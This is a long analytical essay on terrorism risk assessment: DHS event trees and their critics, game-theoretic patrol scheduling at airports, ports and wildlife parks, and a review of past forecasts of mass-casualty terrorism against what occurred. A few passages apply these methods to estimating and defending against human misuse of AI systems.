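The reviewers called their own assumption conservative, as RMS did when it assumed that terrorists maximize damage. The reviewers' assumption is conservative for preparing for the worst, but it probably describes what people in the four classes would do less accurately than the analysts' guesses do, at least for individuals and small groups.

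### The case for fixed probabilities

The department also asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell of the US Army and Detlof von Winterfeldt of the University of Southern California, for a second opinion. In a note that DHS attached to its reply, they defended event trees as one useful tool among several. They wrote that absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to judge but relative ones are easier. Many people who could not say how likely a terrorist group is to use a radiological weapon within ten years would still call it more likely than a nuclear attack, because a nuclear attack is much harder to carry out.

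They addressed the problem of adaptation by setting a baseline. Analysts estimate the probability of each attack given current defenses and current terrorists, then estimate it again when the government adds a defense. In an earlier study of measures to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, von Winterfeldt and a colleague had allowed for the possibility that the measures would deter attackers.

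The two also polled seven prominent experts. Five agreed that event trees were useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods while keeping probabilities. The poll shows that the reviewers had presented a disputed opinion as settled. It is not evidence that Battelle had used event trees well. The question was about the method in general, because some of the seven were not familiar with the department's assessment.

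In 2010 Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues published a longer version of the argument in *Risk Analysis*. One of the colleagues, Steve Bennett, had managed the assessment at the department. They took the usual formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, as a useful first measure of terrorism risk. They also repeated the 2008 note's claim that basing a probability on what we now know is not fundamentally different for terrorists than for storms or machines.

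### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011) responded to that claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown had served on the Council's committee, so people from both sides of the original dispute were now arguing in the same journal.

Brown and Cox first consider an attacker who has read the risk assessment. He may avoid the attacks it ranks as most likely because the defender will be ready for them, which makes the ranking wrong. Or he may be unsure of himself and choose whatever the assessment rates as most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true, as a random ranking would have. These examples are a weak argument against the 2006 assessment because it was secret, although an attacker can see vaccines and guards and infer some of the ranking from them.

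Their stronger argument holds even if nothing leaks. An attacker can investigate his options before choosing, and the defender doesn't know what he will find. In one of their examples, two plans start with a 60% and a 30% chance of success. The probability that the attacker chooses the weaker plan is zero, 30% or 40%, depending on which plans he can test first. If he can test both, there is a 28% chance that he finds neither will work and gives up, so giving attackers more information can reduce the number of attacks.

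Patience also matters, because an attacker who waits for an excellent opportunity will succeed more often against the same defenses than one who takes the first chance. The formula's vulnerability term (the chance that an attack succeeds) therefore depends partly on the attacker.

The example most directly relevant to attacker populations uses invented figures for two classes of attacker, elite and ordinary, and two types of attack.

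| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 successes in 1,000 (50%) | 10 in 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 in 100 (5%) | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 in 1,100 (46%) | 110 in 1,011 (11%) |

B is nearly twice as easy as A for both classes, and looks hard in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made almost all of the attempts at B. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is about four times as likely to succeed as B, and will protect against A. If the new defenses push everyone from A to B, the defender will expect about 230 successes in 2,111 attacks, but the actual number would be about 1,030, up from 615 before the new defenses.

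This is again the trouble with averaging over classes, and displacement makes it worse. Asking experts to think harder about terrorists would not help if nobody on the defender's side knows that the two classes exist. In a reply to Ezell's group, Brown and Cox wrote that such estimates may be "worse than useless". (The example does leave out why elite attackers would try A a thousand times when B was so much easier. Presumably A did more damage or mattered more to them, and then the defender gains something by forcing them to switch.)

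Cox also complained in 2008 that the formula does not show a defender how to divide money among several protections. The National Research Council gives an example where this matters. One cheap measure might work against several agents, none of them near the top of the list, and a government that funded defenses in the order the agents are ranked would miss it.

Brown and Cox recommend choosing defenses that limit the worst expected loss over every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. This is sensible for dividing a budget, but it doesn't estimate yearly harm. They also concede that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. Such a model produces a probability of attack, like the 40% in their own example, which an event tree could use. The remaining disagreement is about whether experts can do this modeling in their heads when they assign a probability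 to each branch. Ezell and von Winterfeldt thought experts could do it well enough for a baseline. Nobody had tested this against real events, and there had been hardly any biological attacks to test it on.

### What changed

DHS publicly promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" from the review, which left the department to decide which ones qualified. For the 2008 assessment, it added indirect economic losses and damage to farming and the environment, and it corrected the formula for repeated attacks. It also planned to consult a much wider range of experts, since most of those for 2006 had come from Battelle. The results were still relative, although Pollock, whose committee was telling DHS to stop, had helped it change how it calculated them.

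The department also kept the event tree. It budgeted for studies of decision models in 2009, and it argued that a simpler scoring method, which it had run alongside the tree in 2006, confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. Both methods came out of the same assessment, so their agreement is weak evidence that the experts were right about terrorists. In 2011 Brown and Cox complained that the department was still using experts' guesses at threat, vulnerability and consequence instead of models of attackers' decisions. The National Academies' 2010 review, which used a looser version of the formula, had been less critical.

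### Chains of probabilities for AI misuse

Many estimates of AI misuse use an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to cause harm. Experts estimate how likely an attacker is to complete each step with and without AI, and the modeler multiplies these probabilities. The objection to fixed probabilities applies to steps where the attacker makes a choice or a defender tries to stop him. It is weak for steps that are hard for technical reasons, such as writing code, because estimating their difficulty doesn't change it.

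The choice of AI model is one such step. If a company makes its chatbot refuse more requests, some attackers will switch to a competitor's or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A chain that holds their choice fixed will wrongly count these attackers' attacks as prevented. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's remedy, estimating again whenever the defenses change, would work here, but AI companies change their models and safeguards every few months, whereas the department had two years between assessments.

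The table of elite and ordinary attackers applies almost unchanged to cyberattacks and fraud. Past success rates for a type of cyberattack reflect who used to attempt it. If AI draws skilled criminals into a type of fraud that only amateurs used to attempt, the amateurs' success rate will understate the risk.

Event trees can also mislead when the uncertainties at different steps are related, which matters more for AI than it did for Battelle. The Council's reviewers told the department to collect single probabilities instead of ranges, because only the average affects the expected result. The department wanted to keep the ranges to show how unsure its experts were. The reviewers' point holds for a whole chain only if the uncertainties at different steps are unrelated. Suppose a chain has five steps, and we think it equally likely that an attacker with AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at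 every step or a 10% chance at every step. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 3% chance of completing the chain. The true figure is about 30%, nearly all of it from the case where his chance is 90% at every step. A model that helps with one step of an attack will often help with the next, so if we misjudge its effect on one step, we are likely to misjudge its effect on others in the same direction.

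A ranking of dangers would be even less useful for AI than it was for vaccines. If a new model tripled the expected harm from every kind of attack, each kind's share of the total would stay the same, but a company deciding whether to release the model needs to know that the total tripled. That requires an estimate of how often people attack. Modelers can count common cybercrimes and see how criminals respond to a new safeguard, but they still need an estimate of the frequency of biological attacks, which the Council's reviewers advised the department to leave out.

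## Security patrols planned as games against an attacker

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began to schedule patrols with a program that calculated attackers' choices itself. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) chose which roads would have vehicle checkpoints, and from November it also assigned police dogs to terminals. The airport had too few officers to watch everything. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by the program's designers Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that the police had previously alternated checkpoints, so that one open today would be closed tomorrow. Anyone could have learned this pattern by watching for a week.

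ARMOR treated the schedule as a Stackelberg game, a kind of attacker-defender game in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower sees it and chooses the best response. The police, as the leader, commit to probabilities, and a computer draws each day's schedule from them. An attacker who watches for months can learn that a checkpoint operates on 70% of mornings, but not whether it will operate tomorrow.

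### Two sites and one guard

Suppose a defender has one guard and two sites, worth 10 and 4 to both the defender and any attacker. The guard stops every attack on the site he is at. He spends a share *p* of his time at the first site and the rest at the second. The average loss from an attack is then 10(1 − *p*) at the first site and 4*p* at the second.

If attackers choose by tossing a coin, the average loss per attack is 5 − 3*p*, where *p* is the share of time spent guarding the first site. The best plan is then to guard the first site all the time, for an average loss of 2.

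Attackers who adapt will all go to the second site under that plan, and the loss is 4. The defender does better by moving the guard around at random. The lowest loss comes when both sites are equally attractive:

$$10(1-p) = 4p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

The loss per attack is then 2.86 wherever the attack comes, so a defender can limit it to that amount without knowing anything about the attackers. Information about them is useful only if it lets him reduce the loss further.

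It sometimes does. Suppose a share *f* of the attackers will only ever attack the first site, perhaps because of what it stands for, and the rest adapt. If the guard is there more than 71% of the time, the adaptable attackers go to the second site and the average loss is

$$L = f \times 10(1-p) + (1-f) \times 4p$$

This loss changes with *p* at a rate of 4 − 14*f*, which is negative when *f* is above 2/7. So if more than 2/7 of attackers have fixed on the first site, guarding it all the time is best again. If half of them have, the loss falls to 2. As *f* passes 2/7, the best plan jumps from guarding the first site 71% of the time to guarding it 100% of the time. A defender who wrongly believes *f* is above 2/7 can lose as much as 4.

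All these losses are per attack. Like the models the National Research Council proposed, the game doesn't estimate how many attacks there will be.

### Types of attacker at the airport

The police in Los Angeles did not know whom they were facing, so ARMOR used a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender gives a probability to each type of attacker. The program looks for the schedule *x* that maximizes

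$$\sum_l \pi_l \, R_l\big(x, a_l(x)\big)$$

where π is the probability that an attacker belongs to type *l*, *a* is that type's best response to the schedule and *R* is the resulting payoff to the police. The types are attacker classes, and the probabilities describe a population. They are shares of attacks, though, so a large class whose members rarely act gets a small probability.

ARMOR's attacker types differed in ability, planning and money. Pita and colleagues give the example of a 20% chance of a well-financed, committed attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur, who would do much less damage. The police asked for four types, whose details are secret. For the dog patrols, the police had up to 784 possible deployments, and each type of attacker could attack any one of seven terminals or stay away.

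The attacker's option not to attack is important in this model. In a test with two attacker types, a second checkpoint was enough to make one type give up. The intent rate therefore depends on the defense, whereas Battelle's experts had entered the frequency of attacks by hand.

The designers also found that the best schedule for two checkpoints hardly changed as the share of one of the two attacker types rose from 10% to 90%. The likely reason is that one type was staying home, and the number of people who stay home doesn't affect where the police should stand. Planners who have to guess the makeup of a population can't always count on this, because in the two-site example, where the fixed attackers never give up, their share matters a great deal.

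In another test, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored higher than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability (1.37 versus −1.47 for one Friday). Both scores were calculated from payoffs that the designers had entered, and both assume that attackers respond as the model predicts. The comparison therefore shows that ARMOR's schedule works well under the model's assumptions, but it can't show that three teams would stop more terrorists than six.

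### Air marshals, ferries and fare dodgers

The Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a successor called IRIS in 2009. Its scheduling problem was harder because each marshal has to fly a round trip. The Coast Guard used another, PROTECT, for patrols, including ferry escorts, in Boston, New York and other ports. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, credit these systems with saving the US government more than $100 million. That claim is about the cost of security and doesn't cover how many attacks the patrols prevented.

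Nobody could measure that directly. In *AI for Social Impact*, a review by some of the systems' developers, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) say that evaluating ARMOR was especially hard because security incidents were so rare. The police used ARMOR for ten years and seized significantly more guns and drugs after adopting it. The Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in its ports after adopting PROTECT, with no extra boats or crews. Better patrols could explain both results, but so could more smuggling. The designers had also built the model mainly with terrorists in mind, not smugglers. Pita and colleagues noted that arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints did not come from a controlled experiment.

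The Los Angeles subway offered a better test, because fare dodgers are common. The first game-based schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept pulling officers off schedule. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions and compared it with the usual patrols over 21 days in 2013. Officers on the new schedules caught significantly more people. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes this as the largest field evaluation of a security game up to then, by duration and number of officers. The trial is decent evidence that the method finds offenders, but a 21-day comparison of catches doesn't show whether fare dodging fell.

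### Attackers who sometimes choose badly

The basic game assumes that attackers always find the best option. A quantal response model assumes only that better options are more likely:

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\lambda U_t}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_s}}$$

Here *q* is the probability of attacking target *t*, *U* is the attacker's expected gain there, and λ measures how reliably he picks the better option. When λ is zero, he chooses at random, and as λ grows, his choices approach those of the perfect attacker in the basic game. The defender's best plan for the two sites worth 10 and 4 changes as follows.

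| λ | Best share of time at the first site | Loss per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 2.76 |
| Very large (always the best option) | 71% | 2.86 |

At 0.5, attackers still make mistakes, but the defender gains only 0.10 by planning for those mistakes. The gain is much larger when attackers barely respond to the guard.

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which the probability of an attack on a target depends on how often guards cover the target and how attractive it is. Researchers can estimate the weight of each factor from data. According to *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018), PROTECT was one of the first systems in use to assume an imperfectly rational attacker.

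When real attacks are too rare to supply the weights, Perrault and colleagues suggest using expert judgment or experiments in which people play the attacker in a game. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports results that held whether novices or security experts played the attacker. This addresses the worry that novices play differently from people who know security, but not the worry that anyone playing a game risks much less than someone planning an attack. Experiments can also miss how attackers learn. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues compared several behavior models in repeated games and criticized existing ones for neglecting how attackers adapt after seeing what worked.

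### What snares can teach

Poachers attack often and leave evidence. Rangers at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they find them. These records gave researchers data on attackers' choices, which they had lacked at airports.

*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) fitted quantal response models to 655 attacks by poachers in Queen Elizabeth, another Ugandan park, in 2012. A model that assumed no particular formula predicted the detailed pattern of attacks better. The paper concludes that poachers' behavior may be more complicated than quantal response allows.

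Later work on PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a system that predicts poaching and plans patrols, relied more on machine learning. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) used six years of records from three parks. Each record covers one square kilometer, usually over three months.

| Park | Records | Records with signs of poaching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
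| Murchison Falls, Uganda | 18,254 | 2,602 | 14.3% |
| Queen Elizabeth, Uganda | 19,864 | 937 | 4.7% |
| Srepok, Cambodia | 43,269 | 155 | 0.36% |

Even with this much data, the predictions were only moderately good. One measure is how often a model rates a random record with poaching as riskier than a random record without it. Random guessing would score 50%. The best methods averaged about 70% at Murchison Falls, 72% at Queen Elizabeth and 78% at Srepok, where the score fell from 85% for 2017 to 68% for 2018. The researchers had up to 18 years of data but trained each model on only three years, because poaching changes as ivory prices rise or a park hires more rangers.

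The first field test sent rangers to two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth that the model rated as dangerous. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of earlier months. Perrault and colleagues present this as a success, but Xu and colleagues rightly call it inconclusive because there was no control group. An eight-month test in 27 areas partly addressed this objection. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometer walked in areas the model rated high risk as in those it rated low risk. In later tests, rangers found poaching in 38 of the square kilometers they searched at Murchison Falls and removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in one month.

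These tests support the map of where poachers set snares. They provide much less evidence about the game, which is supposed to predict how poachers will respond when patrols change. Xu and colleagues also report that allowing for uncertainty in the map increases snare detection by 30% on average, but they calculated that figure from the model's own predictions.

Records of terrorist attacks are much sparser than these. RMS counted three attempted attacks in the United States, and a model with a weight for each feature of a target would fit all three perfectly but fail to predict others. Terrorists' aims also vary more than poachers' do, so pooling attacks from several countries or decades would help less than one might expect.

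Poaching data count attacks rather than attackers. Rangers in Queen Elizabeth made 89,491 observations from 2010 to 2016, of which 2,063 were of poaching activity, and they saw a poacher in only 111 of those. In the data, one man who sets 50 snares looks much like 50 men who set one each. If the number of snares doubled, analysts could not tell from the records whether more people had started poaching or the same people were setting more snares, which the population equation counts separately.

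### Where deterred poachers go

Researchers used the same records to measure displacement. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) modeled the chance that rangers find poaching in a given square kilometer, based on how attractive the place is to poachers, how hard rangers are searching now and how much they patrolled there before. The model has to include current effort, which some earlier studies left out, because rangers who search harder find more snares even if poaching has not changed.

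In every version of the model, more patrols in the past meant less poaching in the same place later. A one-standard-deviation increase in past patrols reduced the odds of finding poaching by between 4% and 26%, with the largest effect over whole years. (The yearly coefficients for the two parks are almost identical, which is odd for places with such different amounts of poaching, so it may be unwise to count them as two independent confirmations.)

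Poaching then rose in neighboring squares. In the model that looked at the immediately surrounding squares, a one-standard-deviation increase in past detections there was associated with about 50% higher odds of poaching in the central square. The study interprets this as displacement. However, it measured poaching that rangers had found nearby, and a gang moving across a district would produce the same pattern even if patrols deterred no one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) tests displacement more directly and reports that more patrols in neighboring areas also increased poaching.

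It is still unclear whether poaching fell across the whole park. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of four protected areas, which found that patrols deterred snaring in only one.

Displacing attackers can still reduce the loss, even when it prevents no attacks. In the two-site example with no guard, every adaptable attacker goes to the first site and the loss is 10. A guard who never leaves that site moves them all to the second, and the loss falls to 4.

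The Ugandan data also cast doubt on the assumption that attackers see the defender's plan. Poachers and rangers hardly ever meet, so Xu and colleagues guessed that poachers learn about patrols mainly when their snares disappear. In most versions of the model, past discoveries of poaching did deter poachers more strongly than past patrolling. The poachers were therefore responding to a partial and delayed picture of the patrols. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges "legitimate concerns" about whether the Stackelberg model fits every case. Whether the attacker can see the plan makes no difference in the two-site example, because 71% is also the best plan against an attacker who can't watch but reasons correctly about what a sensible defender would do. It can make a difference in games where the attacker and the defender value the targets differently.

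### What the attacker wants

The attacker's payoffs are a more serious problem. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. The best schedule covers the targets 50%, 33%, 50% and 67% of the time, so the attacker's average payoff is zero whichever one he attacks. But the defender loses an average of 0.5 if the first target is attacked and 4.67 if the fourth is.

The usual solution assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one that is best for the defender. This assumption can be defended, because the defender can guard the first target very slightly less and make it strictly the most attractive. But this works only if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs almost exactly. In the example, a successful strike on the fourth target is worth 10 to the attacker. If it is really worth 11, the attacker strikes there, and the defender loses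 more than nine times what he expected. At the airport, the payoffs came from security experts and passenger numbers, which are a reasonable guide to the damage an attack would do but a poor guide to how much an attacker would value it.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed a compromise between fixed probabilities and a fully known game. The defender models the attacker's decision and puts a probability distribution on everything about it that he doesn't know. David Banks had served on a National Academy panel that reviewed Homeland Security's risk methods, as he mentions in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)* (Banks, 2008). The method addresses both sides of that dispute because it keeps the department's probabilities but derives them from a model of an attacker who responds to the defender.

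In the two-site example, suppose the defender is unsure what the second site is worth to an attacker and considers every value from 0 to 8 equally likely. His own loss there is still 4. He tries a schedule, has a computer draw thousands of possible attackers from that range, and works out which site each would attack. The share that picks each site is his probability of an attack there. He repeats this for other schedules and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. That schedule puts the guard at the first site 76% of the time. About 39% of the simulated attackers still go there, and the average loss is 2.79. The defender recalculates the probabilities for each schedule, so nobody has to ask the experts again.

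An analyst may also be uncertain about how the attacker thinks. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, suggest that the analyst might assign equal probability to three kinds of opponent: one who plays the equilibrium of a game, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who looks a single step ahead. They object that ordinary game theory assumes ruthless, hyperlogical opponents and so leads to defenses that are too expensive. It also assumes that the players know one another's beliefs, which terrorists have good reason to hide.

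Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defense before choosing, the method gives the same answer as a Bayesian Stackelberg game with the same uncertainty. In that case, it contributes a procedure for coming up with the attacker types. When the two sides choose without seeing each other's moves, the answers can differ.

Researchers have applied the method to several kinds of threat. *Adversarial Risk Analysis: The Somali Pirates Case* (2013) advises a shipowner on which protection to choose and how to respond if pirates attack. It models the pirates' reasoning to estimate the probability of each action they might take. As with airport security, the quality of the answer depends on what the analyst believes about people he can't interview. Banks and colleagues say that the attacker's choice is the hardest quantity to estimate in practice. Breaking that choice into aims, abilities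 and beliefs gives experts easier questions, but it doesn't give them more attacks to check their answers against.

### Games about attacks on AI

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to propose such games for AI. Kim and colleagues, whose group includes one of ARMOR's designers, suggest three uses. A developer could randomize its checks on the people who supply training data, some of whom may be trying to corrupt the model. It could divide its safety reviewers among subjects such as medicine and coding, assuming that an attacker will look for the subject with the fewest checks. It could also decide which of several models should handle which tasks.

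The proposal includes no estimates of harm. It acknowledges the difficulty of determining how much damage each kind of corrupted data does and of learning attackers' behavior from limited records of attempts to get around safeguards. In some versions, the "attacker" stands for whatever failure would be worst. This is a sensible way to decide where to look, but it doesn't provide the frequency needed to calculate a yearly expected loss.

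*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) examines spearphishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular victim. Language models play both sides, and each guesses how the other reasons and revises its guesses as it sees what happens. The example shows that such a game can produce plausible deceptive messages, but it does not estimate how many criminals would send them. Zhang points out that the cybersecurity field's standard catalog of attackers' behavior is also based on past attacks, whereas a developer about to release a model has to reason about people who have not yet acted.

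Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, come closest to a theory of how much to spend. Their defender pays for testing, which finds weaknesses before attackers do, and for repairs after a successful attack. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one that remains, their formula implies that 991 rounds give at least a 95% chance of having found and fixed them all. This holds only if every repair works and survives later updates, and if the list of possible attacks stops growing. But AI systems keep getting new tools and allowing longer conversations, which make new attacks possible. Defenders may then eventually fix every known attack while some other attack is always open.

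The model also gives the cheapest combination of testing and repair that makes searching unprofitable for the attacker. Faster repair can help deter him even if his chance of breaking in stays the same, because he has less time to profit. But Majumdar and Chavan model a single attacker. A real population includes people who can search at low cost and people who would do it for nothing, so the same budget would deter only some of them. To calculate how many, the defender would need to know how attackers' costs and motives are distributed.

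## Forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism and what happened

Defenders can use a patrol game to decide where to stand without estimating how often attacks will come, but governments need such an estimate to decide how much to spend against the worst attacks. In the years after September 11, 2001, several specialists estimated the probability of nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological terrorism by a specific date. Those dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

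*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains the most widely used set of forecasts. Richard Lugar chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and had co-written the law that paid for securing Soviet weapons after the Cold War. He sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied, including former defense secretaries and weapons inspectors.

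| Event | Average for 5 years | Average for 10 years | Median for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 16.4% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 19.7% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20.1% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Dirty bomb (explosives that scatter radioactive material) affecting a major part of a city | 27.1% | 39.8% | 40% |

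*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the four kinds of attack had happened by mid-2023. If the risks were independent, the average forecasts would imply about a 20% chance that none of the four would occur in ten years. That chance is higher if the same conditions make several kinds of attack more likely. The outcome is therefore only mild evidence against the forecasts.

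Lugar's main conclusion was that the combined risk of an attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce either figure from the answers. The figures may have come from combining the medians as if the risks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%, although Lugar warned in the same paragraph that the risks can't be combined this way.

### How 85 experts answered

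Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Asked for the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years, one answered zero and four answered 100%. No such attack occurred in that decade, which disproves only the four forecasts of 100%. Those four also helped pull the average well above the median.

Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from Lugar's charts and found that the kind of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation. Presumably most of the rest came from differences among the respondents, so a different list of 85 names could have produced quite different averages. Booker and colleagues also found about three times as many answers between 50% and 59% as in either neighboring range. Many respondents had probably written 50%, which people sometimes use to mean that they have no idea, but in an average it counts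 the same as a firm belief that the attack is as likely as not.

Critics quoted in the same study suspected that the experts were biased toward alarm, since people who worry about such attacks are more likely to specialize in them, and they gain standing when the danger seems greater. This bias is plausible, but it is hard to distinguish from worry based on knowledge, such as that of someone who has inspected badly guarded stockpiles.

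Lugar wrote that he did not mean the survey as a scientific poll, but few readers repeated the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey by mid-2023, and only 14 of them criticized its methods or results.

### A terrorist bomb at 29%, or one in a million

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, derived a probability from separate estimates of the attackers, their attempts and their success. He assumed that two groups in the world were capable enough to have some chance, and that each had a 30% chance of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or its materials in any year. This gives 0.6 attempts a year. He put the chance that an attempt would succeed in acquiring something at 20%, averaged over four routes. The group then had a 40% chance of turning what it had acquired into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering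 and detonating it:

$$s = 0.20 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.056$$

With six expected attempts in a decade, the chance of at least one explosion is

$$1 - (1 - 0.056)^{6} \approx 29\%$$

Bunn noted that this figure matched the average in Lugar's survey by chance. The match does not independently confirm it, because he and the respondents belonged to the same small field, and some of them had recommended his work in their answers. He offered his inputs as one plausible set and invited readers to try others.

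| Inputs | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|
| As published | 29% |
| Attempts at the rate of the known cases, three to six in 15 years | 11% to 21% |
| Every attempt uses the route with the best odds | 41% |
| Acquiring and converting both half as likely to succeed | 8% |

The first and last rows are Bunn's results, and the middle two come from putting other numbers into his equation. He set the rate of attempts above the known record to allow for undetected attempts, and that allowance alone accounts for a sizable part of the 29%. The third row shows the effect of using fixed probabilities, which the National Research Council objected to in the bioterrorism assessment. Bunn wrote that terrorists would pick the method most likely to work, but in his example they spread their attempts over all four routes.

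The model's main use was to compare policies, but one of the printed results seems to be wrong. Bunn considered a counterterrorism effort that eliminates 20% of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. He reported that this would reduce the ten-year risk threefold, to 9.4%. The calculation appears to apply the 40% cut twice. Applying it once gives 15%, so the effort would still halve the risk.

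In 2009 the political scientist John Mueller reached a much lower figure in *The Atomic Terrorist?* by dividing the task into 20 barriers. He gave the terrorists a 50% chance of passing each barrier, which he considered far too generous for most of them. Their chance of passing all 20 would then be one in 1,048,576. If their chance at each barrier were one in three, the overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

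These numbers depend heavily on how finely one divides the task. Mueller said that he could easily have split some barriers into two or three, and at 50% each, every extra barrier would have halved his answer even though the actual risk was the same. Twenty barriers would give Bunn's 5.6% per attempt if the terrorists had an 87% chance of passing each one. The two men therefore disagreed about whether a capable group usually gets past a typical barrier or fails half the time, which is a much less extreme disagreement than 5.6% against one in a million.

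Mueller tried to define the barriers so that they were independent. But our uncertainties about them are related, as in the five-step chain for AI misuse, because a group that is better organized than we think will do better at nearly all of them. If we again assume that a group is equally likely to have a 90% chance at every barrier or a 10% chance at every barrier, its chance of passing all 20 is 6%. Mueller's strongest evidence is his account of how many separate things have to go right, which supports a low probability but not one as low as one in a million.

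### Forecasts that depend on a definition

In December 2008, a commission created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent predicted that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively. The commission had interviewed more than 250 people. The Cato Institute's *predicting alarmism* criticized it for never explaining, in more than 100 pages, how it arrived at the probability.

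Whether the predicted event happened depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. No terrorist killed large numbers of people with a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon in those five years, so in the ordinary sense of the term it did not happen. But US criminal law defines the term much more broadly. Mueller pointed out that a man in Illinois who bought fake hand grenades from an FBI informant was convicted of attempting to use weapons of mass destruction. By that standard, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 fulfilled the forecast, and prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using such a weapon. Someone also mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator that month, but the letters killed no one.

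Chemical attacks are the hardest to classify. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to several truck bombs. Some of these bombings killed many people, but the explosives caused most of the deaths, so the bombings probably don't count as the chemical attack that Lugar asked about, though a looser reading of his question might include them. The deadliest chemical attack of the survey's ten-year period killed hundreds near Damascus in 2013, but it doesn't count because the Syrian government carried it out and the question was about terrorists.

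Islamic State later used chlorine and mustard agent repeatedly in Iraq and Syria, mainly between 2014 and 2017. The attacks injured many people, but individual attacks usually killed few or none. They did not meet Lugar's requirement of numerous deaths, and most of them came after his ten years had ended. They would have satisfied the commission's looser wording, but they began after its deadline. A forecaster in 2005 would therefore have been right to predict that terrorists would use chemical weapons within ten years, but wrong to predict that they would kill large numbers of people with them.

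Like a loose definition, a condition can make a forecast hard to prove wrong. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who later served on the commission, wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not "on the current path". None occurred. Mueller objected that nobody had defined this path, so anyone could explain the lack of an attack by saying that the path had changed. In an article for NDU Press (2018), Allison asked whether he had been wrong and showed why a small yearly risk matters over a long period. At 10% a year, an attack within 50 years is almost certain, while at 1% a year there is about a 60% chance of avoiding one.

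The physicist Richard Garwin gave a more exact forecast in 2007, when he told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city in the next year was 20%, though it "could be 10 percent". The specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) replied that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% in ten years, and suggested a figure about a tenth as large.

### What quiet years can prove

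If attacks come at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

This lets readers judge how surprising a long period without a mass-casualty attack would be under each forecast. The table extends the forecasts past their original deadlines, which the forecasters may not have intended.

| Forecast, continued at a constant rate | Chance of 20 quiet years | Quiet years before the chance falls to 5% |
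|---|---|---|
| Garwin: 20% a year | 1% | 13 |
| Lugar, all four kinds of attack: 50% in five years | 6% | 22 |
| Bunn: 29% in ten years | 50% | 87 |
| Some analysts whom Bunn mentions: 1% in ten years | 98% | about 3,000 |

Twenty years without the forecast attacks are strong evidence against Garwin's figure, fairly strong evidence against the combined figure in Lugar's survey, and very weak evidence against Bunn's estimate. If we had initially thought Bunn's and Mueller's estimates equally plausible, 20 years without a nuclear attack would move us only to two-to-one odds in favor of Mueller's.

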